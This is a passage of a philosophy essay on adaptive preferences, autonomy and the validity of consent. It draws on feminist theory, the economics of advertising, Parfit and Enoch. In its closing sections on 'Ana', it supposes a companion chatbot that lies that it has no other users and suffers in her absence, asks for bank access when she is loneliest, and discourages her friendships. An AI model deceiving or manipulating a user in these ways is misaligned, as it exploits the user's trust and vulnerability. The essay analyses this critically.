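Studies that follow the same people for years mostly favour the rival hypothesis. Clark, d'Ambrosio and Ghislandi (2016), in *Adaptation to Poverty in Long-Run Panel Data*, used records of almost 54,000 people in Germany from 1985 to 2012. Life satisfaction was lower when people were poor, and lower still when their poverty was deeper. The researchers found little sign that it recovered while the poverty lasted. *Life Satisfaction, Subjective Wealth, and Adaptation to Vulnerability in the Russian Federation* (2020) likewise reports that longer spells of vulnerability,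 the risk of being poor, went with lower life satisfaction between 2002 and 2017. In Swiss data, however, life satisfaction does recover, though satisfaction with one's finances does not.

These results count against the idea that poor people generally become content, but they are less relevant to the village women in Andhra Pradesh. Researchers detect adaptation by comparing a person's satisfaction early and late in a spell of poverty, and many of the people they follow remember better times. A woman who has been poor all her life has no earlier period for comparison. Because the studies measure satisfaction, they can also miss that a dissatisfied person has given up any hope of more.

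Evidence about aspirations is more relevant. LibreTexts cites Tania Burchardt's analysis of the 1970 British Cohort Study, which follows people born in Britain that year. Past deprivation strongly influenced whether sixteen-year-olds who could stay in full-time education chose to do so. Deprived teenagers who left may have learned to want less, or they may have judged, as Baber would suspect, that more schooling was unlikely to benefit people like them. David Clark, who reviewed the evidence in development studies in 2009, found only limited support for the adaptation argument and thought the evidence hard to interpret.

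### Welfare and permission

Even proof that someone had adapted her preferences would not show that her consent was invalid. Nussbaum discounts adaptive preferences when citizens choose basic political principles, but she wants the freedoms those principles guarantee to protect people's choices even when their desires are mistaken. One of her examples is Hamida Khala, a traditional Muslim woman in Pakistan who regretted giving up the veil but vehemently opposed a law that would force other women to wear it. Nussbaum thinks the state should guarantee a woman the option of going unveiled and let her decide whether to use it.

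Sen also distinguishes a person's well-being from her agency, which is her pursuit of whatever goals she has, including goals that do nothing for her own welfare. Consent is largely an exercise of agency. Jayamma's acceptance of her wage is poor evidence that the wage is fair or that she is doing well, but it still makes it permissible for the kiln's owner to employ her, though he may be exploiting her. Otherwise he would wrong her just by employing her, and he could avoid this only by denying her the best option she has.

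The same is true of refusals. Suppose one of the Bengal widows had told a visiting doctor that her health was fine and she did not want to be examined. He would have had good reason to doubt what she said about her health, but no right to examine her.

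## Feminist accounts of desires formed under oppression

Nussbaum's village women had no clean water and did not complain. Feminist philosophers have also written about women who actively want the arrangement that subordinates them. The philosopher John Stuart Mill argued in *The Subjection of Women* (1869) that men had worked to produce such women. Other masters relied on fear to keep their slaves obedient, but men also wanted women's affection, "not a forced slave but a willing one", so they used the whole of a girl's education to teach her submission.

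Mill describes the deliberate instilling of desires, which Elster found implausible. Most later feminist accounts don't depend on such a plan. They focus on whether a woman who has absorbed her society's norms about women acts on desires of her own.

### Deformed desires

The philosopher Ann Cudd calls desires deformed when oppressed people "come to desire that which is oppressive to them" and turn away from goods they would otherwise want. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Feminist Perspectives on Autonomy*, Natalie Stoljar discusses Paul Benson's example of an eighteen-year-old student who excels at her work and has many friends, but feels bad about herself because she does not have the right look. The student spends a lot of time and money on her hair, make-up and body. Stoljar thinks she has absorbed the fashion industry's norm that a woman's worth depends on her appearance,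 and that without that norm she would not want so many beauty treatments.

Sandra Bartky, Ann Cudd and other feminist philosophers use internalization to explain desires formed under oppression, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Perspectives on the Self* (1999). A woman absorbs the norms around her until they shape what she thinks, feels and wants. She may then contribute to her own oppression without realizing it, and the more fully she satisfies her desires, the worse off she becomes. For example, a student who has beauty treatments gets what she wants from each one, but each also reinforces her habit of judging herself by her looks.

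One of the most discussed cases is the Deferential Wife, whom the philosopher Thomas Hill described in 1973. She buys the clothes her husband likes, invites the guests he wants and moves to a new city for his career, treating her own friendships as unimportant. He does not defer to her in return. She forms few interests of her own, counts those she has as less important than his, and is happy with this arrangement.

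Giving the wife more information may not change what she wants. Superson (2005), in *Deformed Desires and Informed Desire Tests*, points out that informed-desire tests like Brandt's do not exclude slavish desires. The philosopher Susan Babbitt explains that even if the wife knew all the facts, reasoned perfectly and could vividly imagine living as her husband's equal, she would still judge that life by her own standards, which rank his convenience above her friendships. Babbitt thinks the wife would need to change her sense of who she is before she could choose differently.

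Superson therefore adds a condition, inspired by Kant, that someone who appreciated her own equal worth could rationally adopt the desire. The wife's desires fail this test. But the test relies on values, whereas Brandt hoped to sort desires without them. Anyone who thinks that wives ought to defer will reject both the test and its result.

### Whether she formed the desire in the right way

On a procedural account of autonomy, a desire is a person's own if she formed or endorsed it in the right way, regardless of what she desires. Many feminists value this neutrality because it allows a devoted mother or an observant believer to be as autonomous as a self-reliant businesswoman. It also distinguishes governing oneself from choosing well.

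Marilyn Friedman asks whether a woman has reflected on her desire and endorsed it as part of what she most deeply cares about, a test the Deferential Wife can pass. Friedman accepts that even a woman who stays with an abusive husband out of religious conviction may be acting autonomously, though reflection under such pressure is a less reliable guide to what she cares about. She treats autonomy as a matter of degree, so the Deferential Wife may be autonomous enough but less autonomous than a woman who rejects the norm of deference. Martin (2024) notes in *Toward An Expressivist View of Women's Autonomy* that Friedman also requires that nobody else have too much controlling power over a woman while she reflects.

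Diana Meyers describes autonomy as a set of skills for finding out what one feels and wants, deciding what kind of person to be, and acting on that decision. She argues that Western societies train girls to be receptive to emotions, which helps them discover what they feel but not define or direct their own lives. The Deferential Wife may run a household expertly without ever having decided for herself whether to be a wife. Meyers recommends education that exercises the missing skills. She describes programmes on female genital cutting in which women explored their feelings about their own sexuality, or imagined the lives of women who shared their religion but not their culture. She does not assume that a woman who still accepts the practice lacks autonomy.

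John Christman considers a desire's history because a hypnotist could implant both a desire to defer and wholehearted approval of it, and examining only the person's present state of mind would not reveal the problem. Christman originally asked whether the person would have resisted the desire if she had paid attention to how it was developing. He now asks whether reflecting on that history would alienate her from the desire, by leading her to judge the desire badly or feel some aversion to it.

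Benson objects to Christman's test because it is not plausible that a person would have resisted a deeply ingrained norm when she judges her upbringing by the standards it gave her. If someone reminds the Deferential Wife that her parents praised her for giving way to her brothers and that every magazine she read told her how to please a husband, she may reply that she is grateful for her upbringing. Christman's later version handles this case slightly better, since she might briefly feel resentment even while approving of how her parents raised her.

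### Luker's interviews and the feminist intuition

Stoljar's objection to procedural accounts relies on a study by Kristin Luker, which Lee (2022) summarizes in *Normative Competence, Autonomy, and Oppression*. Luker interviewed women who knew about contraception and could get it, but had unwanted pregnancies and then abortions. She concluded that they were not irrational, because they had weighed the advantages and disadvantages of contraception and decided to risk going without it. But some of what they weighed came from norms about women. The women said, for example, that it was unseemly for a woman to plan for sex, that bearing children made her worthier, and that it was normal to prove her fertility to a man before he married her.

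Stoljar argues that these women would satisfy the usual procedural conditions because they could endorse their reasons, had coherent preferences, and knew their own minds. Yet she shares what she calls the feminist intuition, that "preferences influenced by oppressive norms of femininity cannot be autonomous". Her explanation is that the women lacked normative competence, which requires true beliefs and the ability to reflect critically on one's decisions. A woman who thinks motherhood makes her more worthy has a false belief, and she cannot recognize it as false because she has internalized the norm. The Deferential Wife lacks normative competence for the same reason, however carefully she reflects.

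Substantive accounts of autonomy, such as Stoljar's, require more than the right process of reflection. Depending on the account, a person may also need certain values or social conditions, or a certain regard for herself.

Elizabeth Sperry replies that Stoljar judged Luker's subjects too quickly. Women in the 1960s had strong economic reasons to marry, and a woman could know that men wanted proof of fertility without agreeing with them. Another woman stopped using contraception because the burden of responsibility kept her from enjoying sex, which Sperry interprets as a protest against oppressive norms. Sperry accepts that some of the women had internalized such norms but, as with Jayamma, their conduct alone does not show which ones.

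Lee finds a different problem with Stoljar's account. Meyers describes a man whose upbringing taught him to dominate his wife and to respect himself even for beating her. He too has absorbed a false norm and cannot see that it is false, so by Stoljar's test he is no more autonomous than Luker's subjects. Lee thinks this must be wrong, because the man's social position gives him advantages that women lack. Stoljar's test would face the same difficulty if we used it to decide whether consent is valid. A man who takes a dangerous job because he believes that real men take risks is also acting on a false norm, but few people would say that his employer wrongs him simply by giving him the work he agreed to do.

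### Self-worth, answerability and power

Benson describes a woman who is imaginative, passionate and prone to outbursts in public. Her husband, a doctor, treats her temperament as a mental illness. She trusts him, and the medical establishment supports him, so she comes to doubt her own competence. She can still reason well, and she would probably pass Christman's test because she accepted the diagnosis for what seemed to be good reasons. Benson argues that she lacks autonomy because she no longer sees herself as fit to answer for what she does. By the same argument, the Deferential Wife lacks autonomy if years of putting herself second have had the same effect. But she might be proud of how well she looks after her husband and sure that she can answer for what she does, in which case Benson's argument would not show that she lacks autonomy. Stoljar makes this objection using the student,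 who may feel fully competent to judge herself by the fashion industry's norms.

Andrea Westlund counts people as self-governing only if they are prepared to respond to other people's criticism. She imagines two fundamentalist women who both accept a subordinate role. Only one takes criticism seriously and answers it, and Westlund counts her as self-governing even if the criticism never persuades her. The Deferential Wife will almost certainly fail this test, because if a friend asks why she gave up her friendships, she can offer only her husband's reasons. Stoljar objects that people who embrace oppressive norms often defend them with great confidence.

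Marina Oshana thinks the Deferential Wife lacks autonomy because she is subservient, not because she wants to be. In Oshana's view, an autonomous person must have actual power over the important matters in her life. Oshana describes a woman under the Taliban who may not support herself, has no legal custody of her children and cannot travel without a male relative. This woman lacks autonomy even if she endorses her way of life. By contrast, a competent prisoner who has just been released is autonomous even if he would rather go back to prison.

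Philosophers call an account of autonomy relational if it gives a person's relationships and society an important role. Friedman and Meyers think these mainly help or hinder the development of the capacity to reflect, while Oshana thinks they are part of what autonomy is. On Oshana's account, two housewives with identical minds can therefore differ in autonomy if only one of them lives in a society that gives her no way to leave.

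### Bargaining with patriarchy

Both approaches have drawbacks. Someone can pass a procedural test even if her upbringing shaped the standards she uses to reflect. A substantive test can identify such cases, but applying it means telling people who already have little power that their choices are not really their own.

Uma Narayan is especially concerned about this loss of authority. She describes the Sufi Pirzadi women of India, who live in relative seclusion and veil in public. They acknowledge that these practices restrict their education and movement and make them dependent on men, but they also value the modesty that veiling signifies and the standing it gives them among Muslim women. Khader (2020), in *The Feminist Case Against Relational Autonomy*, adds that the women depend partly on income from a shrine, which attracts visitors because of the women's visible purity. They are "bargaining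 with patriarchy", Deniz Kandiyoti's phrase for complying with unjust rules in return for real benefits.

Narayan would call a choice autonomous if a normal adult with no serious cognitive or emotional impairments makes it without being literally coerced. The Deferential Wife easily meets this standard. Stoljar thinks the standard overlooks the subtler effects of oppression, but allows that it may be suitable for limiting the state's power to interfere. It may also suit some questions about consent. Agreeing to lend a car, for example, should not require as much self-knowledge as Meyers hopes education will produce.

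Serene Khader distinguishes whether a preference is bad for someone from whether it is her own. In her 2011 book *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment*, she treats a preference as adaptive if it conflicts with a person's basic flourishing, arose under conditions that hinder flourishing, and would probably change under better ones. Such a preference can still be autonomous. Someone who suspects that a woman's preference is adaptive therefore has reason to talk to her and help improve her conditions, but not to assume that she cannot make decisions.

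Khader also argues against accounts like Oshana's, which make just social conditions part of autonomy, by considering what happens when people use them. In one of her examples, Lydia, a lawyer and a woman of colour, straightens her hair, wears expensive clothes and hides her irritation because colleagues might otherwise think her hostile or less competent. If being autonomous means living as though she were already an equal, Lydia has to risk her career. If it means making the most of the opportunities her society offers, she has to go along with the norms that hold women like her back. Neither is a good ideal for someone trying to resist oppression.

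Khader's other main worry is paternalism. The usual objection to forcing people to do what is good for them is that it violates their autonomy. If autonomy partly consists in just conditions, oppressed people have less of it by definition, and the objection protects them less. *What Should Feminists Want from a Conception of Autonomy?* describes a teenage girl who accepts the husband her parents propose because girls who finish school cannot find decent jobs. On such an account, preventing the marriage might increase her autonomy by keeping open her opportunity to study, even though it could leave her in severe poverty. Khader adds that if socialization alone destroyed autonomy, nobody would have any, since boys absorb norms too, such as the belief that men should earn money.

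Oshana accepts that strong paternalism is sometimes justified. Stoljar replies that women need the opportunity to defy oppressive norms, and that supporting this opportunity doesn't mean forcing anyone to take it. Catriona Mackenzie separates a person's opportunities from her ability to decide and from her sense that she is entitled to decide, so a woman may lack opportunities without being a poor decision-maker. Khader answers that Mackenzie still has to explain why a woman's own decision should outweigh new opportunities when the two conflict.

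These arguments do not settle whether an oppressed person's consent is valid. Khader sets that question aside because philosophers usually think the answer depends on the practice. The paternalism worry also changes when somebody else wants to rely on the consent. Suppose the Deferential Wife agrees to sign her savings over to her husband. A court that later lets her reclaim the money restricts what he may keep without forcing her to stop deferring to him, but it also makes it harder for her to give him the money permanently if she wants to.

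The debate about autonomy remains open, and Martin argues that both procedural and substantive accounts miss women who pursue independence in ways that reinforce their subordination. In her main example, a student at Duke University performed in abusive, misogynistic pornography and told an interviewer that the work had given her back her agency. Procedural theorists tend to look for outside pressures, such as another person's control or a lack of education, and find none here. Substantive theorists look for someone who has accepted subordination, but this student valued strength and control. Martin argues that people discover what they want partly by acting, and that their culture determines which actions seem to express it. Her explanation makes sense of the student's words, but she leaves a full account of autonomy for later work.

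In her 2024 revision of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, Stoljar reports that there is no consensus on which account is right, but considerable agreement that oppressive socialization diminishes autonomy. She and others have argued that calling someone's choice non-autonomous is not necessarily disrespectful.

### One influencer or a whole society

Ana does better than the Deferential Wife under most of these accounts.

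| Account | Deferential Wife | Ana |
|---|---|---|
| Friedman | Passes if she endorses deference on reflection | Passes unless the chatbot has too much control over her |
| Christman | Probably passes, since she approves of her upbringing | Passes unless learning how the company shaped her desire alienates her from it |
| Stoljar | Fails, because she has internalized a false norm | Passes unless a similar norm lies behind her desire |
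| Benson | Fails if she has lost her sense of worth | Passes unless she has lost hers |
| Westlund | Fails, because she cannot answer for herself | Passes if she can respond to a sceptical friend |
| Oshana | Fails, because she is subservient | Passes while she has power over her own life |
| Narayan | Passes | Passes |

Ana's good results are only weak evidence that her consent is valid. Most of these accounts are designed to detect the damage oppression does, and a company can cultivate one particular desire without doing that kind of damage. A flattering chatbot might even raise Ana's sense of her own worth.

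The problem of shaped standards also arises with a single influencer. The doctor in Benson's example changed how his wife judged herself, though he had the authority of medicine behind him. A chatbot that talks to Ana every day might similarly change how much privacy she thinks a friend should expect. Friedman's concern about another person's controlling power also applies, if we extend it to a company and its software. Christman's test may be easier to apply to Ana than to the Deferential Wife, since six months of messages are easier to examine than a whole upbringing. Westlund's account suggests checking whether Ana still talks to people who might question her decision. If the chatbot had encouraged her to drop them, it would have removed the people best placed to challenge its influence.

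Other features of oppression depend on many people acting alike. The student hears the same message about beauty from magazines, shops and perhaps her friends, so she has little chance to hear anyone disagree, while Ana can still hear other views unless she has become isolated. Lydia's colleagues and clients would penalize her for defying the norms of her profession, whereas Ana would lose only the chatbot's company by leaving. Enoch thinks injustice in a desire's history matters to whether the desire is autonomous, and a company that charms its users less clearly commits an injustice than a society that teaches women to defer.

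Khader's worry about stigma is also weaker in Ana's case. Deciding that Ana's consent is defective because of what one company did implies nothing about the judgement of women, poor people or any other group. The worry would be stronger if regulators assumed that lonely people in general could not decide for themselves.

A single party can also benefit from norms that society has already taught people. A woman who grew up believing she is responsible for other people's feelings may find it hard to refuse a chatbot that sounds hurt, even though the chatbot's makers did not give her that belief.

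## Consent given to the party that created the desire

Nobody in particular taught the Deferential Wife to defer. The source of a desire is much easier to identify when a company makes people want its product and then sells it to them. Economists have complained about such companies since at least 1934, when Frank Knight deplored the tendency of markets to "produce wants for goods rather than goods for the satisfaction of wants". Steedman's *Advertising, Welfare Economics and Ethics* opens with this line.

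### Galbraith's demons and Hayek's novels

Economists defended ever-rising production on the ground that it satisfied urgent wants. In *The Dependence Effect*, Galbraith (1958) replied that this defence fails if production also creates the wants. He imagined a man whose demons make him want silk shirts. If the demons simply turn up each morning, everyone should applaud his search for shirts. But if he cultivated the demons himself, and every shirt he finds stirs them to greater effort, he might wonder whether he needs more goods or fewer demons.

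Galbraith described two ways in which production creates wants. People see what their neighbours have and want it too, and advertisers set out to create demand. He called the result the dependence effect. He concluded that a society that produces more may be no better off, because it also has more wants to satisfy. He added that created wants cannot be very urgent, since a hungry man doesn't need advertising to make him want food.

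The economist Friedrich Hayek, in *The Non Sequitur of the "Dependence Effect"* (1961), accepted that people learn most of their wants from others but denied that this makes the wants unimportant. He thought that food, shelter and sex are almost the only things we want without having learned to want them from the society around us. Nobody wanted novels before novels existed, but if that made the desire for them worthless, literature would be worthless too, and schools would be wrong to teach children to love poetry.

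Hayek also accused Galbraith of blurring two claims: that producers as a group are one influence among many on what people want, and that any one producer can decide what a particular customer will want. The second doesn't follow from the first, because a producer's rivals are trying to do the same and customers also learn from each other. Hayek conceded that if producers could deliberately determine people's wants, Galbraith's conclusions "would have some validity", but he thought producers could not do this.

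Both of Hayek's reasons are weaker for a companion chatbot. A shopper in 1961 saw many rival displays and could see what her neighbours chose, whereas Ana hears from one system every day, in private, and it can adjust what it says to her replies. Hayek's argument about consumer goods therefore does not settle whether a chatbot can determine what she wants.

One of Galbraith's own examples shows where his argument about urgency goes wrong. He describes a humanitarian who keeps raising money for hospital beds without noticing that the town doctor is knocking people down with his car to keep the beds full. Although the doctor creates the need, a pedestrian with a broken leg still urgently needs a bed. The doctor can't cite the full beds as proof that the town is lucky to have him, and a company likewise can't justify a product merely by citing a desire that it created. But a customer may still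 be able to give permission based on that desire, just as the pedestrian can agree to have her leg set.

### Advertising, addiction and the chance to decide

Philosophers have discussed advertising as a threat to autonomy. In *Advertising and behavior control*, Arrington (1982) asked whether puffery, subliminal advertising and other techniques give people desires that are not their own, make them irrational, leave them unable to choose freely, or put the advertiser in control. He concluded that advertising does none of these things by its nature, or even often. According to a lecture outline on Arrington's article, the fact that a shopper buys only what he wants does not prove he is in control if the manufacturer created the want.

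Roger Crisp, whose cinema example Colburn borrowed, discussed the same four worries and disagreed. He argued in *Persuasive advertising, autonomy, and the creation of desire* that persuasive advertising manipulates people without their knowledge and for no good reason, and causes desires in a way that leaves them no chance to decide. This is convincing for frames of ice cream too brief for anyone to notice, but less so for a billboard, since a driver who knows that a brewery wants him to want beer can still drive past the pub. Ana's case is somewhere between the two. She knows she is talking to a chatbot, but for six months nobody tells her that she has a decision to make about becoming attached to it.

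The philosopher Derek Parfit described a more extreme case in *Reasons and Persons* (1984), in which he offers to inject you with an addictive drug. Every morning afterwards, you will wake with a very strong desire for another injection. The desire is neither pleasant nor painful at first, but it becomes very painful if you don't satisfy it within an hour. Parfit will give you all the drug you need, and the injections feel like nothing. Most people would refuse, yet accepting would make your life better if a life goes better the more desires a person satisfies and the stronger they are. Parfit concluded that a theory that judges lives by satisfied desires should count only global desires, which are about how a large part of a person's life, or all of it, should go.

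Parfit was writing about welfare, but his case also helps in thinking about consent. Suppose he gives you the first injection without asking, and the next morning you hold out your arm for another. Withholding the drug would be cruel, so he may inject you, but your willingness now doesn't excuse the first injection. Now suppose he asks for your house in return for the next dose. You would sign it over eagerly, but few people would think the house was then rightfully his. The threat of pain makes this look like extortion. If there were only the implanted desire and no threat of pain, it would be much less clear what was wrong with the agreement.

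### Why consent depends on autonomy

Enoch has a detailed theory of how the history of a desire can weaken an agreement. He argues that people need the power to consent in order to run their own lives, so he explains that power by the value of autonomy. A woman would not really own her belongings if others were free to use them whatever she said, and she would not be in charge of her sexual life if her saying yes or no made no difference to what others were allowed to do to her. He thinks autonomy is missing from the life of someone who stumbled into a career, and perhaps from that of a cult member who follows the leader's rules to the letter.

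So when an agreement doesn't express a person's autonomy, the main reason for honouring it is missing. Enoch leaves open the possibility that the agreement still counts for something. A power that exists to serve autonomy may keep some force where autonomy is absent, much as freedom of expression also protects speech that brings nobody closer to the truth.

Enoch finds two values in autonomy, which he first distinguished in *Hypothetical Consent and the Value(s) of Autonomy*. Non-alienation is living by one's own deep commitments, and sovereignty is having the last word on a matter. The two usually go together, but a person can have one without the other. If a man who is deeply committed to giving up alcohol weakens at a party and a friend takes the glass out of his hand, his evening fits his commitments better, but the friend has overruled him. The woman who starves herself for her husband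 and sons has the last word about what she eats, so she has sovereignty, but Enoch doubts that the commitment she lives by is really hers.

Enoch rejects several explanations of that doubt, including that her preference is irrational. If someone offered you a fortune to believe that the number of stars in the universe is even, the money would make the belief useful but would not be evidence that it is true. Similarly, scorning the grapes makes the fox feel better but gives him no evidence about the grapes. Enoch thinks many adaptive preferences are irrational in this way. But a desire can still be a person's own even if she has it for the wrong kind of reason.

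A woman who gives up food for her husband under a norm of female sacrifice may approve of her choice however deeply she reflects, so inner conflict does not explain the doubt about her autonomy. Enoch thinks such approval would make her less autonomous, since it would show how deep the oppression goes. The content of her preference does not fully explain the doubt either. If a bully frightened a man into preferring a healthier diet, his new preference would be better but still not fully his own. And in a society without any norm of female sacrifice, a woman might give up food for her husband out of love with no loss of autonomy.

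### When injustice shapes a preference

Enoch therefore looks at how the preference came about. He finds a list of bad causes, such as coercion and manipulation, unsatisfying because it doesn't explain what they have in common. He proposes that a preference lacks autonomy, even if the person endorses it, when conditions that violate her rights shaped it in the appropriate way. The fox's preference in the fable doesn't have this problem, because nobody owed him the grapes. But if he had been entitled to them, and stopped wanting them because Aesop put them out of reach for the sake of the story, his new preference would not be autonomous.

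Enoch supports the proposal mainly by appealing to intuition. To him, someone who acts on a preference caused by injustice seems more like a pawn in someone else's game than the author of her own life. He admits he has no deeper analysis of this authorship.

Much depends on the words "in the appropriate way". Enoch imagines being kidnapped and kept for years in a room with little but a piano. He comes to love playing, and still loves it after his release. The kidnapping is part of the reason he plays, yet his love of the piano seems entirely his own. The injustice was incidental, since a long winter snowed in with a piano could have had the same effect. The starving woman's preference, by contrast, is a response to the norms that wrong her. Enoch cannot state the difference exactly, but he trusts that we can often recognise an irrelevant causal chain.

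An injustice that shapes a person's preference usually reduces their autonomy only if it was done to them. A woman who becomes a campaigner after seeing her neighbours cheated, for example, does not lose autonomy because of what happened to them.

On this theory, the more serious the injustice and the larger its part in producing a preference, the less autonomous the preference is. Enoch thinks a preference may still be autonomous if something other than the injustice would have been enough to produce it. Critics may object that on a demanding theory of justice, most people's preferences would be less than fully autonomous. Enoch replies that this would be a sad fact about politics, not a fault in his theory.

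### The music lover's instruments and the Mormon wife's marriage

Enoch applies the theory to the teenager who gave up composing for philosophy. Suppose she lets a friend take her musical instruments because she no longer cares about them. If she gave up composing because she lacked the talent, the friend has not stolen the instruments, and both of them could complain if the state forbade the gift. But if someone had lied to her about her prospects, or deprived her of chances to play, her consent may not have its full force.

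Enoch also discusses a case from John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty* (1859). Mill condemned Mormon polygamy but opposed using force to stop it, because the women entered these marriages voluntarily. Enoch thinks Mill was wrong to treat their consent as settling the matter. If a woman becomes a third wife only because she has no better option, the choice is still her own, and taking that option away would add an insult to the harm already done to her. But people often consent to one thing rather than another. She agreed to marry this man rather than stay single in a community that looks down on single women, without agreeing that those should be her only choices, so her consent does nothing to justify the actions of whoever limited them.

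A woman may prefer a plural marriage even to an equal one. If unjust treatment gave her that preference, her consent does not express the value of non-alienation, and it may not permit everything that consent normally permits.

Enoch suggests that a woman could still make a preference shaped by injustice her own if she came to understand how injustice shaped it and then endorsed it, as long as injustice did not also shape her reasons for endorsing it. He doesn't specify the details, which are hard to fill in because a woman who has spent her life in one community has few motives that the community did not influence.

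A defect in her consent is not by itself a reason to break up the marriage. Respect for autonomy normally counts against interfering with people's choices, and Enoch claims only that the reason not to interfere is weaker, or absent, when injustice shaped the choice. He supports this by comparing it with the milder duty to help friends with their projects. We have some reason to help a friend with a rather foolish project because it is his life, but that reason is surely weaker if he wants the project only because other people have wronged him.

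Anyone who wants to interfere therefore still needs a reason, such as serious harm to the wife, and there may be strong reasons not to interfere. Prosecuting the husband might do her more harm than good. Officials would struggle to tell a woman with an adaptive preference from one who is making the best of bad options, and it might be wrong for them to inquire at all. Overruling her would also infringe her sovereignty, because it would deny her the last word about her own marriage. Enoch did not settle how much weight sovereignty should have, leaving that for later work.

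### Pettigrew's objections

In *When are choices, actions, and consent based on adaptive preferences nonautonomous?*, Richard Pettigrew (2024) thinks that under Enoch's theory, some perfectly autonomous preferences count as nonautonomous. He describes a gay man in a severely homophobic society who prides himself on never needing help. The man cannot end the street attacks and police intimidation alone, so he grudgingly joins a group of activists. Over time he comes to value working with them so much that he would choose it even if he could succeed by himself. Oppression changed what he wants by making his preferred option impossible, but Pettigrew hesitates to say that the man's choices now lack autonomy.

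In another of Pettigrew's examples, a society lets boys do as they please because it considers them naturally wise, but corrects girls when they are selfish or cruel. The girls adapt to these restrictions and grow up with sounder values than the boys. Pettigrew is reluctant to say that this unjust treatment makes the girls' values any less their own.

Enoch could treat the activist like the kidnapped pianist, since oppression brought the activist into the group but he came to value the work by doing it. This reply is reasonable but relies on the same unexplained difference between appropriate and inappropriate causes. Pettigrew's later essay, *Consent and the Formation of Preferences* (Blog of the APA, 2026), can help explain that difference. He asks how much room an unjust pressure leaves people to make up their own minds. A woman whose family punished her whenever she wanted anything for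 herself had very little room to decide what to want. A man who heard from every film, lesson and relative that only productive lives are worth living had room to decide but no other ideas to consider.

Pettigrew contrasts these two with Holt, who has never wanted children but has one under pressure from society and a partner. Raising the child makes Holt pay attention to things that once seemed dull, such as imaginative play, and see them as part of forming a bond. Pettigrew thinks that if Holt later agrees to have another child, the agreement will be fully effective, because the unjust pressure led Holt to experience parenthood but left Holt free to judge it.

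Pettigrew's other objection in the 2024 paper is that Enoch's theory may be circular. His example is a society in which women's roles involve caring for others and men's roles reward self-interest, and in which each sex comes to prefer the roles on offer. Because everyone gets what they want, whether the society is unjust depends partly on whether their preferences are defective. But for Enoch, that depends on whether the society is unjust. Pettigrew worries that there may be no fact of the matter either way.

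Enoch anticipated part of this problem. He says that the injustice can be an earlier violation of the person's autonomy, but not the same damage to autonomy that it is supposed to explain. So the theory works best when we can identify a wrong without first judging the resulting preference. Beatings, lies and theft all qualify, and real oppression usually includes many such wrongs. The circularity is serious only when the whole complaint is that someone shaped the preference, as it would be against a company that makes its customers want what it sells and does nothing else to them.

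One could try to escape the circle by claiming that people have a right not to have their desires reshaped without permission. A burglar wrongs a householder by entering even if he takes nothing, and a secret campaign to change someone's desires might similarly wrong her even if she ends up with desires that suit her. But this right would need limits, since friends, teachers and novelists also change what people want, usually without asking.

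### Who may act on the consent

Suppose a teacher lies to the music lover about her talent and then buys her cello. It seems to matter that the buyer is the person who lied, but Enoch says in a footnote that her permission lacks full force whether or not the person who takes the instruments is the one who wronged her. A stranger might not know about the lie, though, and this may affect whether he acts as he ought.

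Pettigrew agrees that the problem can extend to people who had no part in the wrong. A guest admires an ornament, and the host offers it to him because a bullying family taught her to want nothing for herself. Pettigrew thinks it would be wrong for the guest to take it, though much less wrong than if the guest had threatened her. He also says that a surgeon should not operate on a patient if the surgeon knows that her family threatened to cut her off unless she signed the consent form.

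A separate principle, expressed in an old legal maxim, bars wrongdoers from profiting from their own wrongs. In *Riggs v. Palmer* (1889), New York's highest court refused to let a young man inherit from the grandfather he had poisoned, although the will was valid. The court based its decision on the grandson's crime and did not need to find any defect in the grandfather's wishes.

The difference matters when other people buy the cello:

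| Buyer | If the music lover's consent is defective | If wrongdoers may not profit |
|---|---|---|
| The teacher who lied | Lacks full permission | May not rely on her consent |
| A dealer who knows about the lie | Lacks full permission | May rely on it, unless he took part in the lie |
| A stranger who knows nothing | Lacks full permission, but is hardly to blame | May rely on it |

The dealer's case supports Enoch's view, because it seems wrong to take advantage of a known lie, even if someone else told it. The stranger's case is less clear. American contract law often protects people in his position. Under the *Restatement (Second) of Contracts*, someone who agreed to a deal because an outsider threatened her can usually cancel it, unless the other party acted in good faith, had no reason to know of the threat, and has already given something of value or materially relied on the deal.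 This rule may be a fair way to divide a loss between two innocent people, so it doesn't show that her consent was sound.

We can accept both principles. One explains why the dealer should hesitate, and the other explains why the teacher has an especially weak claim to the cello even if the lie only slightly influenced her decision to sell. But a wrongdoer may sometimes do what his victim agrees to. If Galbraith's doctor is the only one in town, he may set the leg he broke, as long as the pedestrian agrees, but he should not bill her. So it is more plausible that a wrongdoer may not profit from his victim's consent than that he may never act on it.

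### Ana befriended and Ana deceived

In one version of Ana's case, the company openly says that regular users tend to grow fond of the system, and the system is friendly without pretending to be human or discouraging her from seeing other people. She comes to want to share her life with it and gives it access to her messages and bank account. The company has not lied to her, threatened her or deprived her of anything. On Enoch's theory, no injustice shaped her desire, so its history gives no reason to think her consent lacks force. The maxim about wrongdoers does not apply either, because the company has done no wrong. Pettigrew's test also supports her consent if she has had room to make up her own mind about the system.

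The company still can't use her wish to give it access as evidence that she needed to, for the reason Galbraith gave. Her consent is also limited to the choice she faced. If the company offered only full access or none, she agreed to full access rather than none, but not to the company's decision not to offer her a spending limit.

In the other version, the system falsely tells Ana that it has no other users and that it suffers when she is away. She comes to want to share everything with it largely because of these lies. The circularity objection does not apply here, because lying to her is wrong whatever effect it has on her desires. The lies work because she believes them, so they are not incidental in the way the kidnapping was in the piano case. Enoch would say that her consent may lack full force.

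Taylor argues in *Informed Consent, Autonomy, False Beliefs, and Ignorance* that false beliefs do not make a person's decisions less autonomous. Even if he is right, the company can still be at fault, because it would be profiting from its own lie.

Exploiting loneliness is harder to judge because paying special attention to a lonely person is often kind. *Irrational Advertising and Moral Autonomy* counts advertising that plays on a vulnerability as manipulative because it appeals to something other than reason. By that standard, a system that waits until Ana is at her loneliest to ask for her bank details is manipulating her, even if everything it says is true. If the system also discouraged her from seeing her friends, the company would resemble Galbraith's doctor, because it would be creating the need it was paid to meet. A system that simply kept her company on bad evenings would be neither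 manipulating her nor creating that need.

The size of the defect depends on how much the deception or exploitation contributed to the desire. If Ana would have wanted to give the system access anyway, because it managed her affairs well, her desire may still be autonomous. The company could investigate by comparing users who heard the false claims with similar users who did not, but this would show only the claims' average effect, not their effect on Ana.

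Ana could also learn the truth and decide to keep the arrangement. On Enoch's view, this could make the desire her own if she understood what the company had done and her reasons for staying did not depend on the same deception. Her decision would be more convincing if she made it after some weeks away from the system. Being glad of the result is not enough, because many customers will be glad of it if the company is good at creating attachment.

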